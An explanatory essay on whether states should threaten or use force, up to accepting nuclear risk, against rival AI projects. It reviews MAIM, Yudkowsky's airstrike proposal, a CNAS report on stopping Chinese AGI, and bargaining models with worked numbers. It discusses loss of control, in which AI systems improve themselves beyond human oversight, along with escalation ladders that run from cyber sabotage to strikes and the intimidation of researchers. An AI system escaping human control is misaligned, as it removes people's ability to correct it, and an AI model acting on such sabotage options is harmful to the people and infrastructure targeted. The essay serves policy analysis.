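# Threats of force against rival AI projects: the strategic and ethical debate

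## What does it mean to threaten force against an AI project?

Some writers hold that a state should be ready to use force to stop a rival's AI projects, and a few would accept some risk of nuclear war to do it. These projects are efforts by companies or governments to build the most capable AI systems in the world. They may lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks, or to superintelligence, which is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The states discussed are almost always the United States and China, which lead the field and have nuclear weapons. Either could threaten the other, and a good deal of the literature comes from Americans who worry about a Chinese attack on American laboratories.

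### Chips, data centres and the gap between the two countries

Building a frontier AI model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability, takes huge numbers of specialised chips working together. These chips are a more practical target than software, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests, and argues that governments should treat AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Few companies can make the chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in large data centres that are visible to satellites. The paper estimates that building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

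A satellite picture does not settle what a building is for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Nuclear technology has distinctive infrastructure, but civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so a hall full of chips might be training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions.

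China is short of AI hardware. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the American chip designer Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as China's Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. This compares downloadable models with closed ones, so it only approximates the gap between the countries. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months and blames export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in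 the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. On any of these figures the United States leads, but not by enough for either government to feel safe.

As tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, China's position derives partly from American models and smuggled chips, so it might not all survive an American slowdown. China also has no single project to threaten. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three frontier companies in America and a changing group of dozens in China.

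### Two fears that call for different actions

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe two dangers if a rival builds a very powerful AI. The rival might keep control of it and dominate everyone else, or it might lose control, in which case everyone would suffer, including the rival.

The fear of domination rests on the idea that superintelligence would speed up all military research at once. It might, for instance, reveal where submarines and mobile missile launchers are, or produce a working missile shield. Either would threaten a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the extreme case "trampling", where a state uses such an advantage to undermine another country's survival. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could ever give a state that much power. The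 political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, goes further and argues that AGI will leave nuclear-armed states about as hard to conquer as they are now. Even if he is right, a government could still attack because it believes the danger is real.

Loss of control is a different kind of accident. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a point at which AI systems do AI research by themselves, each generation designing the next faster than people can follow. They judge that if a state ran this process at full speed, loss of control would be "highly likely and the default". They contrast the risks of 10 percent or more that officials might accept in a race with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

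Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish the two fears. A government that fears only domination does not object to superintelligence itself, provided the right country has it. Parity, or a promise it believed, might satisfy that government. Patell and Guest, for example, want the United States to show credibly that it would not trample its adversaries even if it could.

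Such a promise does not address loss of control. A well-meaning rival that cannot control its own system is as dangerous as a hostile one. Strong evidence of safety would help, as would a halt to development, but the halt would also have to cover the threatening state's own laboratories. If Washington threatened Beijing over loss of control while American companies were developing the same kind of system, Beijing could reasonably see the threat as an attempt to build it first.

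The fears also reinforce each other. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials who fear a rival's victory may accept a large risk of losing control of their own AI.

### Deterrence and compellence

Threatening force against an AI project is a form of coercion. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, stresses that coercion works only if the target decides to give in, however unwillingly. Brute force needs no such decision, because the stronger side takes or destroys what it wants. Wrecking a data centre with a missile without warning is brute force, while warning the owner beforehand, or threatening consequences if they rebuild, is coercion.

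Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting something, such as "If you begin a training run above this size, we will disable the site." Compellence is a threat meant to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing, such as "Shut down your current training run by the end of the month, or we will disable the site."

The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in the 1960s to distinguish it from deterrence, and the distinction still applies. In *The Art of Commitment*, he says the difference is who has to make the first move. A driver who parks across a road to block it only has to sit there, and whoever is coming must decide whether to collide. A driver who threatens to ram a parked car to make it move has to build up speed until only the other person can prevent the crash, which is harder to do and harder for the other person to believe.

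Compellence also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. How far compliance must go can also be unclear. "Do not start" is fairly clear, but "stop" could mean pausing a training run, deleting the model or giving up the chips. A government that agreed to a pause would want assurance that a demand for the chips would not follow. Schelling insisted that every coercive threat carries this kind of assurance, that the target will not be attacked if it complies. A rival that expects an attack whatever it does has every reason to speed up its project.

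Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies in which compellence, the use of threats to make a rival change what it is already doing, succeeded only about 35 per cent of the time. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to threaten AI projects, because the projects already exist. Laboratories in both countries train new models all the time, so a purely deterrent threat needs a red line that the rival has not yet reached, meaning a stated act or threshold that is supposed to trigger a response. If the rival crosses it before anyone notices, the same threat becomes compellence. AI development resembles Schelling's example of a child who has been told to stay out of the water and goes in a little at a time.

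Deterrent threats can also differ in content. A threat of denial is a threat to make the project fail, so that the money spent on it is wasted. A threat of punishment is a threat to do harm somewhere other than the project, for example through trade or, in the extreme case, by destroying cities.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

A government may attack first if its threat fails or if it never makes one. A preemptive attack is one made because the attacker believes the other side is about to attack. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006) gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the standard case. The AI version would be a strike on a rival that seemed days away from using a finished system to cripple the attacker's defences.

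A preventive attack targets a threat that the attacker expects to face later, because the attacker thinks waiting would be worse. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, was a preventive attack. Against an AI project, such an attack would be a strike on a data centre while the feared system was still in training.

Nearly all the attacks discussed in this debate would be preventive, even where writers call them preemptive. The label matters because international law is far more tolerant of preemption. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller defines preventive attack broadly enough to include cyberattacks as well as armed force, as long as the action falls outside normal peaceful competition. The attacker need not be the country that is behind. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether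 states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

*Striking First* reduces the choice to two variables: how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise attack, and how much better off the state would be by striking first. The choice is easy when both are high, but that almost never happens. It is very hard when the advantage of striking first is large but nobody knows whether the enemy would ever attack. AI looks like an extreme example of the hard case. A government would have to guess whether the rival's project will succeed, whether success will bring decisive power, and whether the rival would then use that power against it.

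### From sanctions to open strikes

The mildest measures involve no violence. In 1956 President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel stop their military operations against Egypt, and Biddle counts this as compellence. For AI, the obvious economic instrument is the chip supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that US exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A government can use export controls to slow a rival without demanding anything from it. The controls become coercion when the government offers to lift them if the rival changes its behaviour, or threatens to tighten them if it doesn't.

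Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the options beyond sanctions as a ladder of escalation. Espionage comes first, followed by covert sabotage that degrades a project without revealing who did it. Their model for this is Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. The next steps are overt cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them, though they consider such strikes probably unnecessary. The final step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Mueller's list is broader and includes the intimidation or assassination of researchers.

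Mueller also asks how easily the victim can tell who attacked. Secrecy lowers the risk of retaliation but makes coercion harder. If engineers mistake sabotage for an ordinary software fault, their government won't know there is a demand to consider. A state that wants to coerce a rival must eventually reveal what it can do.

### What "nuclear-level" can mean

People who call for nuclear-level deterrence of AI projects may be proposing any of three quite different policies.

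In the most literal case, a government announces that it will answer a rival's attempt at superintelligence with a nuclear strike. The philosopher Bertrand Russell set a precedent of sorts when, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, he proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Schelling's distinction between deterring a rival from acting and compelling it to act matters a great deal here. A deterrent threat can be out of all proportion to what it protects, because if it works nobody has to carry it out. But a threat to launch a nuclear strike unless a rival does something is hard to believe until the strike is under way, when it is too late to prevent the damage.

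A second policy threatens only conventional weapons or cyberattacks, and accepts that nuclear war might follow. The nuclear danger then comes mainly from the target's response. Fearon's chapter explains that the attacker cannot rule this out, because a nuclear-armed state can respond to any kind of coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war if the matter is important enough to it. Patell and Guest think a government that feared for its country's survival might consider that risk worth taking.

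The remaining policy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose as a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. It is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. MAIM threatens each side's AI project and is meant to spare its population. But it would operate alongside MAD, between the same governments, and its escalation ladder ends in wider hostilities. A state that escalated far enough would run the same nuclear risk as one that had started with a missile strike.

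## Who has proposed force against AI projects, and what did they say?

The best-known proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who has warned for more than twenty years that superintelligence could kill everyone. He made it in an essay that TIME published on 29 March 2023. On the same day, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but did not sign, because he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

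His case rests on the prediction that everyone will die if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people with anything like present methods. He considers this the obvious outcome. He argues that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, and that one that didn't care would use their atoms for something else. He says that learning to build superintelligence safely could take thirty years or more, and that a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

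### A worldwide ban with airstrikes behind it

Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap over time because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

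The essay discusses force in only a few sentences. It argues that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". It also argues that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". According to the essay, allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange if that would reduce the risk of large training runs.

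A reader can agree that extinction is worse than nuclear war and still oppose the airstrike. The ranking follows almost directly from Yudkowsky's prediction, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and he expects superintelligence to leave none. Whether to bomb a particular data centre also depends on how likely the strike is to prevent the disaster and how likely the owner is to respond with nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate either in the essay.

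The ban would apply to American laboratories as strictly as to Chinese ones. Yudkowsky wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and he said that anyone who talked of arms races was a fool. He fears loss of control over AI, regardless of who owns the data centre.

### What Yudkowsky said he meant

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that kept researching the technology. The headline bluntly restates something he wrote, but his essay does not propose that nuclear threat.

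Many people online called the essay an incitement to violence. Others objected to what it proposed. Readers debated a copy of it, under its original title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. One reader was alarmed that a prominent member of their community wanted governments to commit in advance to striking other countries, including nuclear powers. This reader saw it as a reason to reject naive utilitarianism, the crude view that a good enough expected outcome can justify almost any act.

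Yudkowsky replied with two notes, which now accompany copies of the TIME essay. In the first, dated 30 March, he said he was calling for law and a treaty. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and that an honest advocate of a treaty should admit that enforcing it may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He said he had stated this potential harm so that opponents could argue that it was too great. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and warned that describing his proposal as "violence" might encourage real terrorism.

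In a second note a day later, Yudkowsky explained that the allies should destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He held that the owner would then be responsible for any nuclear exchange. He had not proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

He also explained why the allies should announce all this beforehand. Suppose Britain, the United States and China came to believe that a GPU cluster in Russia might kill everyone, and Russia promised to answer any attack with nuclear weapons. If Russia wrongly expected the allies to back down, the result could be a nuclear war that neither side had expected. Yudkowsky thinks that unclear intentions of this kind started both world wars. He adds that the allies should be explicit even if they are wrong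 about the danger, because Russia needs to know how they will act. This is a good argument for clarity, but war could still follow if Russia understood the allies perfectly and refused to give way because it had made a public commitment of its own.

The two notes are hard to reconcile. In the first, Yudkowsky compares enforcing a treaty to policing, where the law already binds the person who breaks it. In the second, he concedes that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare its intention to strike a non-signatory. He cites Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent. In his example, the allies would be imposing a rule on Russia, which has agreed to nothing. He saw no alternative, because a plan that needed every country's consent would never work. He did not expect governments to adopt even the coalition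 version, and wrote, "I expect that we all die."

Others have since worked on the details. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage has proposed a threat by a coalition of states.

### An earlier argument for negotiating first

Before the essay appeared, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum had considered a similar choice, which they called the "rival AI deployment problem". In this scenario, a government has convincing evidence that a rival has a more than 75 per cent chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The government can accept this, negotiate an agreement before the rival deploys the system, or threaten the rival in order to delay or stop the project.

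To sharpen the dilemma, the contributor assumes that AGI arrives suddenly as a single system, that states control the projects, and that each state knows how far its rival has progressed. The contributor's own examples make the last assumption doubtful. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb sooner than the United States expected, and in the late 1950s American officials believed in a large Soviet missile force that did not exist. A government that misjudged an AI project as badly might threaten war over a system that was years away, or miss one that was nearly finished.

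Smaller countries would probably have to accept what the rival did. Great powers usually resist threats to their position, although the contributor notes that the Soviet leadership accepted the end of the Soviet Union without a major war and that Britain gave up its place as the leading power to the United States.

Coercion is attractive because a government can start it without anyone's agreement. Governments have used sanctions, sabotage and the threat of conventional strikes against Iran's nuclear programme. But sanctions and sabotage may only delay a determined rival. A government that has tried them and failed will be tempted to escalate, and may end up in a war it didn't plan.

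The contributor therefore leans towards an agreement with two main clauses. Under the first, neither side would deploy its system until someone had proved that it was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. Under the second, the two sides would agree on what the system was for. They could easily agree on medical research but could never agree on spreading one government's ideology, and many purposes fall between these two. Research in fundamental physics could lead to new sources of energy or to new weapons, and an AI tasked with preventing global catastrophes might have to spy on other countries and interfere in their affairs.

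The contributor concludes that such an agreement might be "the least-bad option", mainly because doing nothing is unlikely and coercion could be catastrophic. But the contributor does not know whether either government could convince the other that it was keeping the agreement. If neither could, they would return to making threats.

The contributor also warns those who simply want their own country to win the race that the loser can respond with threats. Three years after Yudkowsky's essay, an American think tank considered what the United States might do if it were losing.

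### A report on stopping China

By the end of 2025, Washington's discussions of AI included the use of force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had proposed a strategy that year based on sabotaging rival projects. That December, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), described opinions ranging from a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI to military preemption to stop anyone from building it. The commentary recommended humility, since no one knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do.

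Jacob Stokes, the deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program, went into more detail in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published on 27 August. He takes no position on whether AGI will arrive. He supposes that it is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He considers four situations:

- both countries are pursuing AGI
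- one of them is about to get it
- only one has it
- both have it

Stokes is fairly sceptical about the idea of a race with a single prize. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. He also does not think that China is as devoted to AGI as Silicon Valley is. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but might never reach the top.

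Only one of the report's nine recommendations concerns stopping China. Stokes wants the government to run a "scenario exercise", a planning game in which officials work through a hypothetical crisis, to find out when and how it might step in to prevent Chinese AGI. He also wants better ways of tracking progress towards AGI, and diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. Earlier in the year, Stokes and Remler (2026) had urged President Trump to discuss military AI with Xi Jinping, partly because successful talks would make conflict between the two countries less likely.

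Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. He thinks China's own record of alleged intellectual property theft would justify this. His position here is very different from Yudkowsky's. Stokes discusses loss of control as one danger, but a government that feared AGI no matter who owned it would have little reason to steal a copy. The advice makes sense if the main worry is that China will have AGI and the United States won't.

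### Planning for a strike and calling for one

The report mentions bombing and sabotage in its body, but not in its summary or list of recommendations. News articles spread those passages. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins also quotes the sentence "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions."

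Stokes wrote that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. According to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

At an online event on 3 September he went a little further than the list of recommendations, saying that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. This is still planning, but it is also a step towards being able to act, because officials who have decided what evidence would justify an attack may start looking for it.

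Wilkins's article puts the report's warning about crossing a threshold directly before Stokes's remark at the event that "trying to think through the particulars of that" would be especially important. This makes Stokes seem to mean the particulars of bombing, when he was talking about the intelligence that agencies would need.

The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, wrongly attributes that instruction to Stokes. He wanted the government to study military strikes as one of several possible responses, alongside diplomacy, espionage and cyberattack. Wilkins's headline, that it is time to consider strikes, is much closer to his position. Both headlines also play up a job Stokes used to hold. He worked on Vice President Biden's national security staff as senior adviser to Biden's national security adviser, according to *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024)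 from the USCC, a congressional commission on relations with China.

The headlines were inaccurate, but the proposal could still do harm. Stokes included preventive strikes, carried out before China had AGI, among the options to study, though his own analysis gives reasons to doubt them. If a country gains power from AGI only gradually, as it learns to use the technology, the United States would have time to respond in less dangerous ways. Stokes also allows that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. Officials would then have no clear moment to strike, and could easily attack too late or for no reason.

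### Hartung and Hu Xijin respond

The idea of attacking Chinese data centres struck William Hartung as "the height of recklessness". He analyses arms policy for a non-profit in Washington, the Project on Government Oversight. The Chinese-language site 华侨网 used the phrase in the headline of its report, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). Hartung warned that such an attack could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He also objected to bombing a building because of what its owner might do with it later. Better intelligence could weaken that second objection, at least if it revealed what a data centre was training, but it would not address the risk of war.

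The most aggressive reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The Taiwanese site 蕃新聞 summarised his 5 September article in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). Hu argued that China should treat a military attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by striking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States itself. He called nuclear weapons China's final card in a military confrontation with America and wanted the arsenal to keep growing.

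Hu said that he did not want a war. He wanted to deter Americans from a strike by convincing them that the consequences would be too severe. His threat undermines the main appeal of a conventional strike, which is the hope that the fighting would stay limited to a few buildings. Hu holds no government office, and his article does not commit Beijing to anything, but it is a reasonable indication of the pressure Chinese leaders would face to retaliate after an attack on the mainland.

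Hu also refused to dismiss Stokes as a fantasist, because Stokes had worked in the White House and held a position at an influential think tank. Hu thought some American strategists may see military force as a last resort for keeping their country's technological lead. A report that is mostly a call for officials to think ahead can therefore have effects before anyone acts on it. If Chinese planners conclude that the United States may bomb their data centres, they have a reason to hide or defend them and to develop AI faster.

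### What governments have adopted

No government has publicly adopted a policy of attacking or threatening to attack rival AI projects. As 华侨网 acknowledged in an otherwise furious article, a think tank's report is not an American government decision. Secret plans may exist, but they cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about them. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, argue that advanced AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading powers already deter each other, whatever their official policies.

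In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show that a state may treat commercial computing as a military target, but Iran was fighting a war that had already begun, not trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

Washington and Beijing were moving towards talks when the argument over Stokes's report broke out. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions. 蕃新聞 reported on 6 September that the two governments were preparing their first formal dialogue on AI safety for the middle of the month, ahead of a meeting between the leaders in Washington. The best result Stokes could foresee was that both sides would find the talks constructive.

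## Why would a state attack a rival's AI project instead of bargaining?

The United States and China would both lose a great deal in a war over AI, so there ought to be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that this is true of almost any war. If two governments have a rough idea of how a war would end, they can agree on a similar outcome in advance and avoid the losses of fighting. An explanation of why they fight therefore has to show not only that one of them expected to gain, but also why it couldn't get at least as much from a deal.

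Fearon gives the example of two players who have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Each player would win $50 on average, so war is worth $30 to each after subtracting the $20. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31. If one player were stronger, the acceptable splits would move in that player's favour, but they wouldn't disappear.

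Secrecy can prevent a deal. Suppose two players are dividing $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no division can satisfy them both. They could compare their strengths, but each has a reason to exaggerate, so neither has a reason to believe the other. Before their war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia of how good its forces were just by describing them, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

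An AI project's capabilities are easy to hide, because a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show what is running inside. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts that a rival's capabilities will become even harder to judge once companies use their best models internally for longer before releasing them.

### Why a rising state's promises fail

The other obstacle is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a bargain that would suit both sides fails. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence, and China is thinking of sabotaging or bombing the project. The United States could offer China a generous share of the benefits. But China can foresee that once the system works, the United States could break the agreement, and no court or police force could stop it.

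This can happen even if neither government is greedy or dishonest. In Fearon's model, each understands the other's motives perfectly and both want to avoid a war. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" when its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack later.

Fearon's main historical illustration is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to avoid an attack by promising restraint in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have had every reason to push harder there, and Austria would have had to put up with it, so the promise would have had little credibility. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

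Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI would make such promises even harder to believe. First, the reward for breaking a promise could be enormous, while the penalty might shrink. If AI made the United States many times richer, a sum that looks like a serious guarantee today could seem trivial. Second, leaders may change their minds once they have overwhelming power, or be replaced, so even a rival who completely trusts the current president has to worry about the next one.

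A state may also struggle to find a concession it can safely make. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Similarly, a government that bought off a rival with AI chips would be helping that rival to overtake it.

In Fearon's account, the rising state has one way to avoid an attack, which is to limit its new strength or give some of it away. In classical European diplomacy, a country that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack. For AI, this might mean giving a rival access to a powerful model, or keeping one's own models below an agreed limit.

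### Putting numbers on the choice

A simple formula can show when attacking is better than waiting. Suppose two countries divide a prize worth 1 every year, and one of them is in decline.

- p is the share that the declining state could expect from a war now, and p′ is the share it could expect from a war after the shift in power.
- c is the yearly cost of war.
- d is the discount factor, meaning how much a benefit next year is worth today.
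- e is the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war, and K is the cost of that war.

The declining state should attack if:

(p − c)/(1 − d) − eK > 1 + d(p′ − c)/(1 − d)

The left side is the value of attacking now, summed over all future years, minus the expected cost of nuclear escalation. The right side is the most the state can get from peace. This year the rival hands over the whole prize, worth 1. From next year on, the rival is stronger and offers only p′ − c, just enough to make war not worthwhile. This follows Fearon's reasoning, except that he subtracts the cost of war only once and has no term for nuclear escalation.

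If p = 0.6, p′ = 0.2, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, and there is no nuclear risk, attacking is worth 0.5 a year forever, a discounted total of 5. Even if the rival gives up everything it has for a year, waiting is worth only 1 this year and 0.1 in each later year, a discounted total of 1.9. The rival therefore cannot offer enough to prevent an attack.

If K = 100, a nuclear war is ten times as bad as losing the entire prize for ever. Each percentage point of nuclear risk then reduces the value of attacking by 1, so attacking is better than waiting only if the risk is below 3.1 per cent. If K were 1,000, the limit would be 0.31 per cent. No government can estimate the chance of escalation that precisely, so the formula can't settle whether to attack. It is more useful for finding out which circumstances make an attack tempting.

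The speed of the decline has a large effect. If the declining state's share fell evenly from 0.6 to 0.2 over eight years, waiting would be worth 5.05 at the start, and the rival could concede enough each year to prevent an attack. The duration of the rival's advantage also matters. If it lasted only one year, waiting would be worth 5.14, provided the rival didn't use that year to make its gains permanent. Patell and Guest make the related point that a country that expects to catch up needs to trust its rival only until it catches up.

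The formula also assumes that an attack permanently prevents the shift. If bombing a data centre only delayed the shift by three years, attacking would be worth about 2.1, and the government could accept a nuclear risk of less than 0.2 per cent.

The example understates the case for attack because it leaves out the risk that a war fought after the shift could also become nuclear. A rival who knows this can offer even less. Once the risk passes 1 per cent, the declining state's threat to fight later is worthless, so the rival can take the whole prize from next year. Waiting is then worth only 1, and attacking is better than waiting up to a risk of 4 per cent. A government that fears nuclear war may therefore feel some pressure to act before its rival can exploit that fear.

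### How sure does the attacker have to be?

The example so far assumes that the declining state knows the shift is coming. With AI, it would have to guess. Suppose that if the rival's project fails, the declining state keeps its share of 0.6 every year, which is worth 6. An attack is worth 5, so peace is better if the project fails but much worse, at 1.9, if the shift happens.

At a nuclear risk of 1 per cent, attack is worth 4, and the state has to be about 49 per cent sure that the shift is real before attack becomes the better choice. The required certainty rises quickly with the nuclear risk:

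| Chance of nuclear escalation | How sure the state must be that the shift is real |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 2% | 73% |
| 3% | 98% |

A threshold of 49 per cent is alarmingly low. A government would attack if it were 50 per cent sure that a rival's project would change the balance of power, and about half of such attacks would hit projects that were never going to do so.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how uncertainty about a rival's military investments can cause a war that full knowledge would have prevented. Debs and Monteiro observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from such investments, which a government can choose not to make. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, its threat to attack before the investment takes effect is enough to deter the government from making it. If the investment is hard to see, the government may be tempted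 to complete it in secret before revealing it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

Their model depends on a delay between investing and becoming stronger. David Lake, responding to them on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, calls this delay the key innovation, because it gives the other side time to attack. Their main case is the Iraq War of 2003.

AI fits this model only in part. Satellite pictures give a government the kind of partial knowledge that Debs and Monteiro consider dangerous. But much of the investment comes from companies that want to sell AI products, and a threat that would persuade a government to cancel a weapons programme may not persuade it to shut down one of its largest industries. In that case the shift in power is more like ordinary economic growth, and perfect visibility might not prevent war.

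Being able to see a rival's AI project also does little to deter it if nobody believes the threat of attack. In the worked example, when the chance of nuclear escalation is above 3.1 per cent, the rising state can build openly because it knows that an attack would do its rival more harm than good.

Debs and Monteiro's problem changes again if the worried government can wait and learn more. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), which Burdette and Demelash cite, models a weapons programme that develops over time while a rival observes it imperfectly. The same approach can be applied to the numbers above.

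Suppose that the nuclear risk is 1 per cent and a government is 60 per cent sure that the shift is coming. If it must decide now or never, it attacks, because attacking is worth 4 and waiting about 3.5. But if it can keep its share of 0.6 for another year, learn whether the shift is coming, and attack then if it is, waiting is worth about 4.9. Attacking at once is then better only if a real shift would have more than a 57 per cent chance of happening unnoticed during the year. For a government that is already certain, the threshold is only about 7 per cent, because it has less to learn by waiting.

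The main pressure to attack early therefore comes from the fear of waiting too long. Stokes suggests that AGI might arrive without any visible sign, which a nervous government could take as a reason to strike sooner.

### Preventing a monopoly or keeping one

Burdette and Demelash, whose work RAND later published, set out the conditions under which a government might be tempted to attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses their paper in his newsletter. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the framework has four variables:

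- what kind of shift in power the leaders expect
- how well the various preventive measures would work
- how much those measures would cost
- whether the leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable

Most of these have a counterpart in the formula. The last doesn't, because Fearon's rising state always uses its new strength. A real state might not, so a government that expected decent treatment from a stronger rival would see less difference between p and p′. Burdette and Demelash count both war and extreme demands by a stronger rival as forms of conflict.

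They find that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Likewise, in the worked example, the same loss of power led to an attack when it came all at once and to a bargain when it took eight years.

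Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios to examine how these pressures might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a preventive war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The second conclusion is striking because much of the debate imagines the attacker as a desperate country that is about to lose the race.

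They may be right, partly because a country that already has AGI knows that the technology works, while a country without it has to guess. If the leader is 90 per cent sure that a rival's AGI would shift the balance, it could accept a nuclear risk of up to about 2.7 per cent. A laggard that is 50 per cent sure could accept only about 1 per cent. The leader might also have better means of attack, such as cyberattacks that AGI had made cheaper. But if a rival catches up, the leader falls only to parity, which is a much smaller loss than coming under another country's control. A leader that understood this might tolerate a rival's AGI.

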